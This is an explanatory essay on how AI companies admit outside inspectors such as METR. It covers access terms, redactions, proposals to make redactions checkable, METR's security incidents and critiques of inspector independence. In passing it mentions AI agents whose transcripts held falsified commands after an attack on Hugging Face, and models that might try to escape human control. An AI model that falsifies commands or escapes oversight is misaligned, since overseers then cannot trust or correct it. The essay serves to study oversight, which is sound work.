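The people who approve, override and inspect AI agents usually work for the company that runs them, so AI companies have begun to admit outside inspectors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

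In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The third arrangement has the widest reach and the least detail. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

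| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| What can the inspector see? | Internal tools, at about the level of Anthropic's risk assessors | Material within each agreed scope | A promise to hire an auditor doesn't settle this |
| Does the public learn of a redaction? | Yes, in METR's November reports | This depends on what each assessor may disclose | A promise to hire an auditor doesn't settle this |

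The company chooses its inspector in every case, as platforms do for their audits under the DSA. The arrangements differ more in what the inspector can see, and access to raw records matters most. METR could detect falsified commands after the Hugging Face attack because it had the agents' full transcripts, whereas a summary by OpenAI's staff might have left out the falsified commands.

### What a redaction hides

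On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

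METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusions. This matters more because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

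According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. That is broader than the categories agreed in the October arrangement, so the terms may have differed.

Access still let METR notice something that outsiders could not. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under a factor of two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed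 the company's early-warning threshold.

Evaluators had weaker rights earlier in the year. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR removed some supporting details without marking each cut. METR had also offered the companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without the public finding out. The companies decided which non-public evidence could appear but had no editorial control, according to METR.

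The number of redactions is a poor measure of an inspector's freedom. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, so they may have had less confidential information to reveal. Inspectors with deeper access will probably face more redactions.

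METR could make the cuts easier to check by depositing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its full report with a witness before Anthropic saw the text, then publishing a version that states the length of each cut and the reason for it. A regulator or court that later obtained the full report could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. The hash would not show whether a cut was justified. In Danny Mekić's case against X, the appeal judges read the uncensored notes and rejected most of X's redactions. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic itself decides what falls within the agreed categories.

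### Secrecy, money and independence

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Agents' transcripts can also contain customers' private code and documents. Anthropic limited its own study of real sessions to accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and an outside inspector has no stronger claim to other accounts' data.

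Inspectors can also leak secrets or have them stolen. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, which they discuss under codenames (METR, 2026).

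These are good reasons to restrict raw transcripts, but weaker ones to restrict conclusions. The commercial argument is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because information that would help a rival may also be the best evidence of risk.

Critics doubt that the inspectors are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not, arguing that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards for accountants.

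Anthropic has compared the six METR employees to resident bank examiners. The employees have similar access but less authority, because examiners work for the state and a bank can't make them leave.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but that companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR therefore depends more on the companies' goodwill than on fees. It acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with them, and that this affected the design of its pilot, including the silent exit option.

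Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The company plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

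Even an independent inspector needs precise claims to check. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can check whether Engineer 22 approved change 4f2a, but has to rely far more on judgement to assess a claim like "our models are safe". Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence, because standards can't develop from judgements that nobody else can examine.

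Inspectors need their own audit trail too. A log of which transcripts they opened would show whether they had read the raw evidence or relied on summaries, and would help trace a leak. But if the company could watch that log live, it would learn what the inspectors suspected before they finished. A third party could hold the log until the inspectors publish.
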